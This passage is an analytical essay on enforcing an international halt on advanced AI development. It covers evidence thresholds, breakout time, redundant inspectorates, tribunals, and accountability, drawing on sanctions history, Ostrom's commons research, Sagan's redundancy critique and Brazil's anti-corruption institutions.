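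A year later, the Council's members still disagreed about whether the sanctions existed. In September 2026, Russia and China opposed a push to reactivate the committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The panel of experts stayed empty because appointing its members required consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). An American diplomat complained that members had also delayed or refused expert appointments for Yemen and the Central African Republic (Associated Press, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*).

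Snapback restored UN sanctions on Iran in thirty days despite objections from two permanent members of the Security Council, either of which could have vetoed an ordinary resolution. But governments still have to carry out the sanctions, and China, which buys most of Iran's exported oil, does not accept that they are valid.

An AI halt could use defaults that depend less on cooperation from the accused country and its allies. Countries that make advanced chips could, for example, issue export licences that expire every month unless inspectors have had access. Chips could also require a code at regular intervals to keep working, although nobody has yet made such locks secure enough to rely on. The treaty should specify who can trigger the default and which court decides, within days, whether they did so properly.

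### How much suspicion is enough?

A default rule that favours action still needs a standard of evidence. By the formula given earlier, the recipient should act once the probability of a violation exceeds *W* / (*W* + *M*), where *W* is the harm from acting when there is no violation and *M* is the harm from missing a real one. If *W* is 1 and *M* is 99, the threshold is 1 per cent, and at exactly that probability 99 of every 100 targets are innocent.

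A threshold this low is very useful to a government looking for a pretext. Suppose a country has 1,000 large industrial buildings and one contains a secret cluster. Satellites detect a suspicious heat pattern at 90 per cent of secret clusters but also at 5 per cent of innocent buildings, such as bakeries and cold stores. About 50 innocent buildings will have the pattern. The chance that a building with the pattern contains the cluster is 0.9 / (0.9 + 50), or just under 2 per cent. That is above the threshold, so a hostile government could choose whichever of the 50 belonged to its strongest commercial rival and justify the choice with genuine evidence and the formula.

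False accusations also make honest ones less useful. Suppose half of all complaints rest on real heat patterns, and governments invent the other half, choosing buildings at random. The average chance that an accused building is guilty falls to about 0.9 per cent. If the tribunal can't tell real complaints from invented ones, it should now ignore them all.

Starting with steps that are easy to undo makes wrongful action much less harmful. These figures are invented, with *M* fixed at 99:

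| Step | Harm if the target is innocent (*W*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Two-week shutdown | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Removing the chips | 1 | 1% |
| Air strike risking a wider war | 99 | 50% |

The thresholds for the gentler steps are somewhat too low, because an inspection stops nothing unless somebody acts on what the inspectors find.

Lower thresholds make pretexts easier to find, but the accuser gains less from them because it delays its rival's laboratory by two weeks instead of destroying it. The delays can still add up. If rivals used all twenty of a country's yearly challenge inspections on one company, and each shut it down for two weeks, the company would lose 280 days.

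One remedy is to make accusers share the risk. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council considers whether a state that abused its right to an inspection should pay some of the cost. A halt treaty could go further and require a deposit with every complaint. The EU can similarly require a deposit of 0.2 per cent of GDP from countries under suspicion, which they get back with interest once they correct the problem. An accuser could get its deposit back unless a tribunal found that it had acted in bad faith. It should not lose the money merely for being wrong, since at these thresholds nearly every honest accuser will be wrong.

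### Decision time and breakout time

Even a good default rule fails if the decision comes too late. Breakout time is the time between a violator's first forbidden step and the point at which nobody can stop it from succeeding. Detection, deliberation, enforcement and any delay in passing the case between institutions all have to fit into that time.

The time available to respond to a violation may shrink without anyone noticing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one of which might secretly resume work to catch up with the other. The leader's time to respond is the time its rival needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If catching up takes twelve months and restarting takes four, the leader has eight months to discover the secret work. If the rival then acquires enough chips to catch up in five months, the leader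 has one month, even though the visible gap between their AI systems hasn't changed. In the model, the countries must spend more and more on monitoring, until it costs more than the cooperation is worth.

The same thing happens with computing limits. The next table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes reach the limits in the US–China draft if the chips run at half their peak speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Limit for further training (10^23 FLOP) | Limit for any training run (10^24 FLOP) |
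|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 days | 117 days |
| 2,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 20,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 34 minutes | 6 hours |

Suppose an inspectorate, a tribunal and an enforcement council act one after another and each need two days. In six days they could stop the 200-chip cluster before it reached either limit, and the 2,000-chip cluster before it reached the higher limit but not the lower one. They would be too late for the larger clusters.

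A developer can pass a limit without building a superintelligence, as companies had already done with dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP by 2025. The real deadline is therefore later than the table suggests, but nobody knows by how much. Large clusters are harder to hide, because 20,000 H100s cost about $600 million and need as much electricity as a small town.

Still, no committee can deliberate within three hours. For large declared clusters, somebody has to decide in advance, for instance by giving resident inspectors a standing order to cut the power if they can no longer monitor what the chips are doing. For hidden clusters, a single official needs the power to order a shutdown on the first day, with the tribunal reviewing the order afterwards. Separate institutions can then take the time they need, because the violator has stopped making progress.

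Scher and colleagues would let the draft treaty's Director-General change some rules alone for thirty days if inaction would be a security risk. The power covers the computing limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research. It does not cover action against a particular violator, so it would not by itself authorise shutting down the undeclared cluster.

The Director-General's power to lower the limit immediately would be most useful after a technical surprise. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, reduced the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold. If somebody discovered another improvement of that size, the Director-General could lower the limit from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP the same day.

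The weakness is that the limit goes back up after thirty days if either the United States or China refuses to confirm the change, even though the discovery is still known. A company that wanted to use the discovery would only have to wait a month. The text also gives each Council member a veto over the Technical Body's decisions but does not specify whether members can use it during the thirty days. If they can, an emergency change might be overturned within hours. It is also unclear whether the Director-General can renew a change that has lapsed, or use the emergency power to loosen a limit.

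It would be safer to keep a tighter emergency limit in force unless both Council members voted to end it, while still requiring both to approve any loosening. But a Director-General backed by one of the two governments could then restrict ordinary AI research indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would extend the tighter limit for six months at a time if a panel of scientists from outside both countries confirmed the danger.

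The same power should cover temporary shutdowns, but these should lapse under a different rule. If an order expired two weeks after it was issued, a guilty host state would keep inspectors out until then. The two weeks should therefore start only when inspectors get full access. An innocent state could then get its chips back sooner by letting inspectors in promptly.

### Ending the halt

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions under which the draft treaty's Council could end the halt. AI researchers would need years of success in making systems do what people intend, and a settled view of which methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse. A globally monitored project might then do the development.

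People will disagree about whether such conditions hold, so the outcome could depend on the default rule. Under the draft treaty, the halt continues if the parties disagree. Under the arms control treaties that Finke describes, the limits generally end if the parties disagree. The START treaty of 1991 limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons for fifteen years, with the option of five-year extensions. New START, a later treaty with Russia, allowed one extension, which Washington and Moscow agreed on in 2021, days before the treaty was due to expire. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty ran out in February 2026. An expiry date forces governments to negotiate, but it also gives the side that wants the limits to end a reason to stall.

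The error formula mostly favours prolonging a halt. Let *q* be the probability that AI development is still too dangerous to resume. Lifting the halt is better than waiting only if *q* < *W* / (*W* + *M*), where *W* is now the harm from waiting unnecessarily and *M* the harm from resuming too early. If another year of unnecessary waiting causes 1 unit of harm and resuming too early causes 99, members should lift the halt only when *q* is below 1 per cent.

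That assumes they will reconsider the question a year later. If disagreement would prolong the halt for thirty years, *W* is 30 and the threshold rises to 23 per cent. A halt that continues by default therefore needs a fixed date on which members must vote again after seeing new evidence. Otherwise, people who were 90 per cent sure that development was safe would have good reason to oppose the default.

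Prolonging a halt also has risks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement. Any member can withdraw with twelve months' notice. The draft agreement would require it to surrender or disable its large clusters first, and other members could still attack its AI projects afterwards. Those terms might deter a small country, but the United States or China would probably keep its chips. If a veto prolonged the halt against the wishes of either, that country might leave.

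The body that enforces the halt should probably not decide alone whether to end it, because its staff, budget and influence depend on the halt continuing. An enforcer that expected to run the first project afterwards would instead be biased toward ending it. The enforcer should give evidence, since it knows a lot about attempted violations, but a separate scientific panel could report on whether the conditions for ending the halt have been met. Member states, including those with no AI company hoping to be first, could then decide by a wide majority.

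Governments could also lift the halt in stages, for instance by raising the computing limit tenfold for a year and letting it fall back unless they voted to keep it. An increase is much harder to undo than the temporary shutdown, because once a company has trained a more capable model, lowering the limit doesn't remove the model, and someone may already have stolen a copy. Each stage would therefore need the same wide majority before it began, and the new models would have to stay in monitored facilities until the members voted again.

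## When do several bodies doing the same job help?

In the 1950s many American reformers thought that big cities had too many governments, and wanted to merge the towns, counties and water districts around each city into one. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) argued that this patchwork, which they called polycentric, might work better than it looked. Its formally independent bodies form a working system only if they take account of each other, for instance by competing, signing contracts or bringing disputes to a central body. Two inspectorates that never compare their figures would not form such a system.

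Elinor Ostrom, who worked on these ideas with her husband Vincent, who co-wrote the 1961 paper, later studied the police in 80 metropolitan areas. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) explains that the most efficient forces in areas with many police forces achieved more with the same resources than the most efficient forces elsewhere, although reformers had expected such areas to be wasteful. But two forces rarely served the same residents, and efficiency was also higher where only a few organisations ran crime laboratories and radio systems. This is good evidence for giving each country its own chip inspectorate and having the inspectorates share a laboratory that can analyse training logs, but much weaker evidence for sending two inspectorates to the same data centre.

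### Fisheries, forests and irrigation

Elinor Ostrom is best known for her work on common-pool resources, such as fisheries and forests. It is hard to keep people out of them, and whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. Many economists assumed that the users would ruin such a resource unless a government or a private owner took charge. Ostrom found many communities that had looked after theirs for generations. She looked for specific rules that they shared and had to give up, because the rules differed too much from place to place. In 1990 she published eight broader "design principles" that the lasting arrangements tended to follow. Four of them are especially relevant to a halt:

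- Monitors check the resource and the people using it, and the monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start low and rise if someone repeats an offence or commits a serious one.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, close to home.
- If the resource is part of a larger system, its governance has nested layers. Farmers might run their own ditch, for example, while a larger association runs the canal that feeds it.

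*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that bore on the principles. It scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. It also coded 77 individual cases, recording where possible whether the community had followed each principle and whether it had managed its resource successfully. The table shows how often communities succeeded with and without each principle.

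| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors check the users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties rise gradually | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Disputes are quick and cheap to settle | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Governance has nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Making monitors answer to the users has the strongest support of any principle. Two forests in Nepal show why this might matter. In one, local households hired, paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, and people were starting to take too much wood. Nested layers, the feature closest to polycentric governance, have the weakest support, and the difference in the last row could fairly easily be due to chance.

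These are correlations in published case studies, and most of the cases lacked information on several of the principles. Cause and effect can also be reversed. One study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in poor condition.

### Does this apply to a halt?

A halt on advanced AI development may fail because of a single project, whereas a fishery can survive some cheating. If five boats out of a hundred double their catch, the total rises by 5 per cent, and the fish may well recover.

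Suppose nineteen of twenty countries each catch 95 per cent of forbidden projects, and the twentieth catches 20 per cent. The average of 91 per cent would protect a fishery well, but anyone planning a forbidden AI project would put it in the twentieth country. So the earlier warning about trial and error applies to the local experiments that polycentric governance encourages.

Fishermen also want fish to catch next year, so a monitor who answers to them has a reason to be strict. An AI company that thinks it can control a superintelligence may expect to gain from breaking a halt, and a monitor who answered to AI companies would have a reason to be lenient. The equivalent of the Nepalese households would be the people a forbidden project endangers, but that is practically everyone, and they can't all supervise an inspector.

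Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, makes a related criticism of Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who sees promise in fragmented AI governance. Chesterman accepts that polycentric governance lets institutions experiment and learn from each other. But he argues that the states and companies with real power over AI have different incentives and no common plan, and that a few private companies make many of the most important decisions.

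Communication is another difference. In laboratory experiments that Ostrom describes, eight people each decided how many tokens to put into a shared resource. The group would have earned most with 36 tokens in total, and game theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64. Players who could not talk to each other put in even more. Players who met face to face overused the resource less, even though nobody could enforce their promises. Rival governments can talk too, but they spend a lot of money hiding things from each other.

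Gradual penalties would also suit most violations of a halt, which would probably be late declarations or small overruns, though they would be absurd for someone about to finish a superintelligence. Ostrom and her colleagues found no community that relied on the "grim trigger", a threat to abandon all restraint if anyone cheats. A halt between two rivals could easily end up relying on it, with each threatening to resume AI development if the other breaks a rule. Smaller penalties would let them respond to a late declaration without ending the halt.

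### Two monitors and one cluster

The case for duplicate monitors is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an inspectorate has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a secret cluster and a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a building without one. Suppose also that a second inspectorate is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

If an alarm from either body is enough, the cluster escapes only if both miss it, so the chance of detection rises to 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent. The chance of a false alarm about an innocent building also rises, to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. If both must agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.05², or 0.25 per cent, but the chance of detection also falls, to 0.6², or 36 per cent.

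The inspectorates' mistakes probably won't be independent. If both use satellites to look for heat, both may miss a cluster cooled by a cold river and suspect the same bakery, which also gives off heat. The next table includes a case in which the two inspectorates rely on the same evidence half the time and always reach the same result when they do. The last two columns use the earlier example of a country with 1,000 large buildings, one of which hides a cluster.

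| Rule | Detection | False alarm | Innocent buildings flagged | Chance that a flagged building is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inspectorate | 60% | 5% | 50 | 1.2% |
| Either of two, independent | 84% | 9.75% | 97 | 0.9% |
| Either of two, half shared | 72% | 7.4% | 74 | 1.0% |
| Both of two, independent | 36% | 0.25% | 2.5 | 13% |
| Both of two, half shared | 48% | 2.6% | 26 | 1.8% |

Agreement between two independent inspectorates makes an accusation about ten times as credible, but only one and a half times as credible if they share half their evidence. A government that hears the same warning from two agencies should therefore check whether both relied on the same satellite before taking drastic action. Even the 13 per cent is far too low to justify an air strike under the thresholds worked out earlier.

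The two rules can also work together. One alarm could be enough to send inspectors, but removing the chips before an inspection would require two alarms.

With a third independent inspectorate, the rule can be that any two of the three must agree before raising an alarm. The chance of detection is then 65 per cent and the chance of a false alarm is 0.7 per cent, both better than a single inspectorate achieves. With only two inspectorates, no rule can improve on both unless it also takes into account how strong each one's evidence is.

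Several bodies doing the same job help most when they use different methods. One inspectorate could trace chip sales while another looked for unexplained electricity use, since someone who hides a cluster's electricity use may not have hidden the purchase of its chips. The separate American and Chinese verification programmes in the US–China draft treaty would have different spies and satellites, so some of their mistakes should be independent.

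### Landau's airliner and Sagan's guards

Martin Landau gave the classic defence of duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He had been on an airliner with a damaged rudder, which the pilot landed by using other features of the aircraft. An airliner is reliable because it has more parts than it strictly needs. Landau thought duplication could make public agencies more reliable too, although reformers tended to treat every overlap as waste.

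In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau also argued that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. If one inspectorate counts 1,940 chips in a data centre that holds 2,000, its report looks correct until a second inspectorate counts 2,000. Detecting errors this way doesn't depend on a voting rule.

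After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, all of which apply to inspectors.

The first is a common-mode error, a single fault that disables every part at once. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose three hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. Extra parts can also introduce such faults. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first stops, but it can also catch fire and bring the aircraft down.

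Guards can do similar damage by helping the attackers. Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. An inspector who warned the operators of a secret cluster could likewise defeat every inspectorate at once. Suppose each inspectorate has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a cluster, and a 10 per cent chance of employing someone who would warn its operators in time to hide it from everybody. With one inspectorate, the chance of catching the cluster is 54 per cent. A second raises it to 68 per cent, a third adds almost nothing, and a fourth reduces it to 64 per cent. Inspectorates should therefore keep their plans for a visit from one another and share their findings afterwards.

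Sagan's second problem is shirking. People check less carefully when they know others will check too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because of switches installed upside down. Norman suspects having so many reviewers was part of the reason nobody noticed the mistake.

Shirking does more harm the faster each person's effort falls as others are added. Bunn (2004) shows this in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* by changing one assumption in Sagan's example. Sagan assumed that a single guard is 75 per cent effective and that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Two guards are then 84 per cent effective together, and six are useless. If each extra guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value, their combined effectiveness peaks at about 92 per cent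 with five guards. There was no public data on which assumption was closer to the truth.

Two inspectorates would do worse than one careful inspectorate only if laziness cut each one's chance of detecting a cluster from 60 per cent to below 37 per cent. Ten would do worse only if each one's chance fell below about 9 per cent, which seems quite possible if every inspector assumes that nine others are looking.

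The third problem is overconfidence, as when drivers with seat belts drive faster. A council with two inspectorates might feel safe enough to permit many more large clusters. Adding the second inspectorate reduces the share of secret projects that escape detection from 40 to 16 per cent. If the looser rules led to two and a half times as many secret projects, as many would escape detection as with one inspectorate.

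Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas by simulating a government that keeps hiring guards until people feel safe. Infiltrators made the policy backfire because the government hired guards faster than it could vet and supervise them, and shirking made the problem worse. Overconfidence alone did not make the policy backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. A halt that began in an emergency would be particularly exposed to infiltration, since governments would be hiring inspectors in a hurry.

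More staff can also help with the problems Sagan describes. Bunn points out that a larger force can require two people to be present for every sensitive task, so that a traitor can't act alone. Two inspectorates could apply the same rule to training log access, for instance.

Bunn also recommends collecting evidence from mock attacks, which nuclear sites already hold. Governments could test chip inspectorates by hiding harmless decoys, and industrial heaters would be enough to test the satellites. If two inspectorates each found 60 of 100 decoys and their mistakes were independent, about 16 decoys would escape both. If 28 escaped both, the correlation between their mistakes would be about 0.5, and the governments would learn that they were getting much less than two independent opinions.

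### Brazil's auditors, police and courts

In Brazil, several federal bodies look for and investigate corruption, but the courts have the final say on punishing it. Prado and Carson (2014) argue in *Brazilian Anti-Corruption Legislation and its Enforcement* that this difference helps explain why the country became good at uncovering corruption but rarely punished it.

Two bodies audit federal spending. The Federal Audit Court mostly checks whether the paperwork is in order. The Office of the Comptroller General also checks whether government programmes work, and audits randomly chosen towns. In 2004 its auditors noticed that some towns had paid for new ambulances and received used ones, or ones that did not run. The police later found that a criminal group had sold 1,000 overpriced ambulances for about $55 million in total. The Audit Court had missed the scheme, and repeating its own checks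 would probably not have exposed it, because the fraud showed up in the vehicles and not in the accounts.

A second body can also help when the first finds a problem and ignores it. In 1992 the Audit Court's staff reported serious irregularities in plans for a new labour court building in São Paulo. The politically appointed ministers who run the Audit Court took four years to rule, and then let construction continue. An opposition member of Congress went to the public prosecutors, who discovered that a judge with a million-dollar apartment in Miami was among those taking money from the project. The scheme had inflated the building's cost nearly fourfold.

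The same problem could arise during a halt if the director of an inspectorate ignored a report by its own engineers. The engineers would then need an independent body to report to.

Duplicate investigation has had more mixed results in Brazil, where the federal police and federal prosecutors can both investigate crimes. Prado and Carson found that they worked well together on some large operations, but in serious everyday cases they communicated by memo about once a month, and they sometimes undermined each other. The prosecutors are also independent of one another, so if one declines to pursue a case, another may take it up. This makes it harder to stop a case by bribing a single prosecutor, but two prosecutors may do the same work without knowing it.

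When enforcing a halt, rival investigators would be a bigger problem than rival satellites. If two teams enter a data centre separately, the first may alter logs the second needs, or alert the staff to what the inspectors are looking for. It would be better to send one team with members from both inspectorates, and to let either inspectorate open an investigation if the other refuses.

Brazil was bad at punishing corruption. The auditors can impose their own penalties, but anyone they punish can appeal to the ordinary courts, which are slow and formal. Prosecutors in São Paulo brought 572 civil suits under a 1992 anti-corruption law, and about fifteen years later fewer than ten had reached a final result. All 72 members of Congress whom an inquiry recommended expelling over the ambulances kept their seats.

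Prado and Carson acknowledge that they can't prove that duplication improved detection. The federal police also got more money and staff during those years. A single well-functioning court system might also have punished corruption effectively. But the comparison suggests that a halt enforced by excellent inspectors and one paralysed tribunal would produce many reports and very few shutdowns.

### Why two tribunals are worse than two inspectorates

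Creating a second tribunal to get around a paralysed one can lead to disputes over which has jurisdiction. Brazil tried something similar in 1992, with a law that let prosecutors bring civil cases against corrupt officials where a criminal case would be too hard to prove. *When Institutional Multiplicity Backfires* (Ferreira, 2021) reports that the law did not specify which court should try senior politicians. Many argued that only the Supreme Court or the legislature could judge them, and the courts spent years on that question before they got to the alleged corruption. Ferreira also warns that overlapping cases can punish a person several times for one act.

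Some of the politicians were forum shopping, which Cihon, Maas and Kemp list among the risks of fragmented AI governance. Two tribunals would also make a wrong result more likely, as two reviewers of a project do. If each is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time, a guilty state that needs only one acquittal has a 19 per cent chance of escaping. An innocent state has the same chance of being condemned if one conviction is enough. Tribunals that want cases also have a reason to please whoever chooses between them, as rival licensing agencies do.

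It helps to have more than one inspectorate, because a disagreement between them is useful information and somebody can go and look again. But if two tribunals disagree, the operators of a data centre will have one order to switch off their chips and another allowing them to continue, and each government will obey the ruling it prefers.

An appeal court gives some of the benefits of a second opinion without these problems. It hears a case only after the first tribunal has ruled, and its ruling replaces the earlier one. A treaty could also name a reserve tribunal that takes over, using the same files and rules, only if the main one has too few judges to sit. A state that caused the vacancies would then gain nothing from them.

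### Several enforcers, one order

If several states may enforce a halt on their own judgement, the state most willing to act decides for all of them. Suppose four states would bomb a suspicious data centre only if they were 60 per cent sure that it was breaking the halt, and a fifth would do it at 20 per cent. If all five see the same evidence, the data centre will be bombed once a breach looks 20 per cent likely. Adding states also raises the chance of an honest mistake. If each of five states has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that an attack is justified, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them attacks is 23 per cent.

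Sanctions can fail in the opposite way. A country that stops selling chips to a violator loses the sales, while everybody shares the benefit, so each country may wait for the others to act. Several independent enforcers could easily launch too many air strikes and impose too few export bans.

Duplication is much safer if the enforcers are allowed to act only on a tribunal's order. Suppose each of two countries could disable a cluster, one by withholding codes that the chips need and the other by cutting off the network connections. If each has a 70 per cent chance of carrying out the tribunal's order, independently of the other, the chance that at least one does so is 91 per cent.

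Under Brazil's Clean Record Law of 2010, electoral courts can bar a politician from the next election once a separate court has convicted them of certain crimes, even while an appeal is pending. The electoral courts do not have to hold another trial, and they barred 330 candidates in the law's first year. A halt treaty could likewise let chip-exporting countries suspend sales as soon as a tribunal found a violation, without each having to examine the evidence again. This is a reasonable rule for exports, because sales could resume if the accused party won its appeal, but it would be a terrible rule for bombing, which cannot be undone.

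## Who answers for wrongful or failed enforcement?

No appeal can undo the worst mistakes in enforcing a halt, but a treaty can at least make the people responsible answer for them.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, stresses that officials must answer to a specific audience, or "forum", that can question them. The consequences officials face can be informal, such as a ruined career, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, can't punish anybody, but they can still be effective if a parliament reads their reports and presses a minister to act.

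Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish accountability, which operates after an action, from checks and balances, which prevent an action by requiring someone else's consent. In the US–China draft treaty, a Council member's veto over the Technical Body is a check, while the Council's power to recall the Director-General is a form of accountability. A halt could have strong checks and very little accountability. If three institutions must all approve a shutdown, any of them can block it, but if they approve a wrongful one, all three have a reason to defend it.

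Grant and Keohane also don't count the unilateral use of force as accountability, although governments often call it that, because accountability requires both sides to accept the standards and the judge. A state that takes a Protective Action under the draft treaty should therefore also have to answer to somebody.

### The states that gave the power, or the people it affects?

In what Grant and Keohane call the delegation model, officials answer to those who gave them power, which in a halt would be the member states. In the participation model, officials answer to those their decisions affect. These would include a medical institute whose chips inspectors switched off, its patients, and everyone a secret superintelligence might endanger.

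Grant and Keohane list seven ways of holding power to account in world politics. They argue that international organisations are more accountable than critics think, but mainly to powerful states. The table applies their list to the Technical Body.

| Mechanism | Who could use it | What the Technical Body or its staff could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The Director-General, against inspectors | Careers |
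| Supervisory | The Executive Council | The Director-General's post |
| Fiscal | The United States and China, as the Council's first members | Funding |
| Legal | Nobody, since the draft has no independent court | Nothing |
| Market | Nobody, since the Technical Body has no investors or customers | Nothing |
| Peer | National safety institutes | Cooperation |
| Public reputation | Scientists, the press and ordinary members | Prestige |

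The medical institute could only complain to the press.

Grant and Keohane argue that judges should not be treated as agents who do what their employers want, because their duties include resisting the people who appointed them when the law requires it. The same is true of inspectors, though member states will be tempted to treat them as agents. When the Americans had José Bustani removed from the chemical weapons agency, they were in a sense holding him to account, but for failing to do as they wished. A treaty could let members dismiss a director only for listed reasons, such as negligence, and let a tribunal check whether the reason was genuine.

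The people affected by enforcement can't sensibly vote on each inspection, because some of them will be guilty, but they could have a right to sue. Laboratory owners will complain about wrongful shutdowns, often the same day, but nobody will sue over a secret cluster that inspectors failed to find. Member states have a stronger reason to look for those failures. Officials enforcing a halt therefore need to answer to both courts and member states, even though they will face what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, in which several forums judge the same conduct by different standards.

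### Many hands

Suppose an analyst at the inspectorate thinks the heat pattern over the medical institute is ambiguous. A manager removes this doubt from the report to make it clearer. The tribunal trusts the report, and the enforcement council cuts off the institute's power, ruining a drug trial. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

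Bovens says a forum can hold the whole organisation liable, blame the person at the top, blame every member equally, or judge each person by what they did. Making the organisation liable is the quickest way to compensate the institute, because nobody has to prove which official made the mistake. But if that is the only response, the manager who removed the doubt may do it again. Blaming every member equally would punish the analyst who was right.

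Judging individual officials means assessing their excuses. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same, because if it clears one official, it clears all of them. Ignorance is no excuse if the official should have known that this kind of mistake was likely. If an inspectorate rewards staff for finding violations, its head should expect that a manager will exaggerate a report, even without knowing which one. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that all their options were bad, and they can still answer for the one they picked.

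Even so, Thompson finds that the blame due to individuals often adds up to much less than the harm the organisation caused. The fault may lie in how the organisation works, for example if the inspectorate's form has no space for doubts. Thompson proposes appointing named overseers to find and fix such faults, so that people know whom to blame if the faults remain. The overseers must be independent but know the organisation well, which is difficult because the people who know it best usually have friends there.

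Governments often prefer reviews that blame nobody. The 9/11 Commission chose not to assign individual blame. One of its chairmen later said that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission, because its members were both Republicans and Democrats. A panel of American and Chinese officials reviewing a failed inspection would be under at least as much strain.

A single authority largely avoids the disputes over blame that Hamilton warned about, but its director controls the files that would show what went wrong and may appoint the people who review them. If several bodies share the power, each keeps its own files and can expose the others' mistakes. Somebody still has to be responsible for what happens between them, such as whether an analyst's doubts reach the tribunal.

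### Do people punish failure more when responsibility is clear?

Political scientists have tested this using election results. Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, analysed 102 elections in 19 industrialised democracies. According to the summary in *Is 'Clarity of Responsibility' Important for Economic Voting?* (Royed, Leyden and Borrelli, 2000), they found that voters held governing parties responsible for the economy only when it was clear who was in charge.

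Later tests cast doubt on whether dividing power between institutions was the reason. Hobolt, Tilley and Banducci (2013), in *Clarity of responsibility*, used surveys from 27 European countries to separate the effect of formal rules that disperse power from the effect of a disunited government. Voters were better at holding a government to account if it was cohesive and easy to identify, but the formal rules had no direct effect. Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2017), in *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote*, also found that institutional rules did not significantly change how much economic growth affected elections overall.

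Voters can assign responsibility when power is divided, if each job clearly belongs to someone. *Collective Decision Making and the Economic Vote* (Duch and Falcó-Gimeno, 2021) used 297 surveys from 28 democracies to study how voters judge coalition parties. Where each party ran its own ministries without much interference, voters held the finance minister's party more responsible for the economy and the prime minister's party less. In survey experiments in Ireland and the Netherlands, people who read about a coalition of this kind also punished the finance minister's party more.

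But people may overlook those who block a decision. In laboratory experiments by Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson, groups divided money and the recipients could punish individual members for an unfair division. The recipients mainly punished the member who proposed the division and had the most votes. There was only weak evidence that they targeted members with a veto.

When responsibility is unclear, people also tend to blame the side they already dislike. *Ambiguous Attribution* reports a survey in which voters who were happy with public healthcare credited the level of government run by their own party, while unhappy voters blamed the level run by the party they disliked. The paper's model shows that unbiased voters could do the same, because people who don't know who is responsible can reasonably rely on what they already believe about each party.

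This evidence applies only loosely to a halt. Voters don't elect inspectorates, and they notice unemployment much more easily than a computing cluster that inspectors missed. The governments judging a halt's institutions would have more expertise than most voters, but they would also have allies to protect. If responsibility were unclear, the United States and China could each blame every failure on an inspector or judge from the other country. The experiments also suggest that a state that vetoed a justified inspection might escape much of the blame. A treaty could make that harder by requiring states to publish their reasons for every veto.

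### A blacklist without hearings

The UN's terrorism sanctions show how a body that judges its own decisions can come under outside review. In 1999 the Security Council set up a committee of its fifteen members to run sanctions on the Taliban, and soon extended the sanctions to al-Qaida. Every country had to freeze the assets of anyone the committee listed, and the committee gave these people no hearing. It decided by consensus, so a single member could keep a name on the list.

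In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman who denied any link to terrorism. The EU froze his assets within days. Kadi couldn't sue the Security Council, so he challenged the EU regulation that carried out its decision. A lower EU court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review such measures.

The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008. It held that it could review any EU regulation, even one that a UN resolution required, and that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to defend himself, to judicial review and to property. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission obtained a summary of the UN committee's reasons, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and put him back on the list.

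Kadi sued again. In July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU needed evidence for at least one of its reasons for sanctioning him. Some of the allegations were specific enough for Kadi to answer, but the EU had produced no evidence for them.

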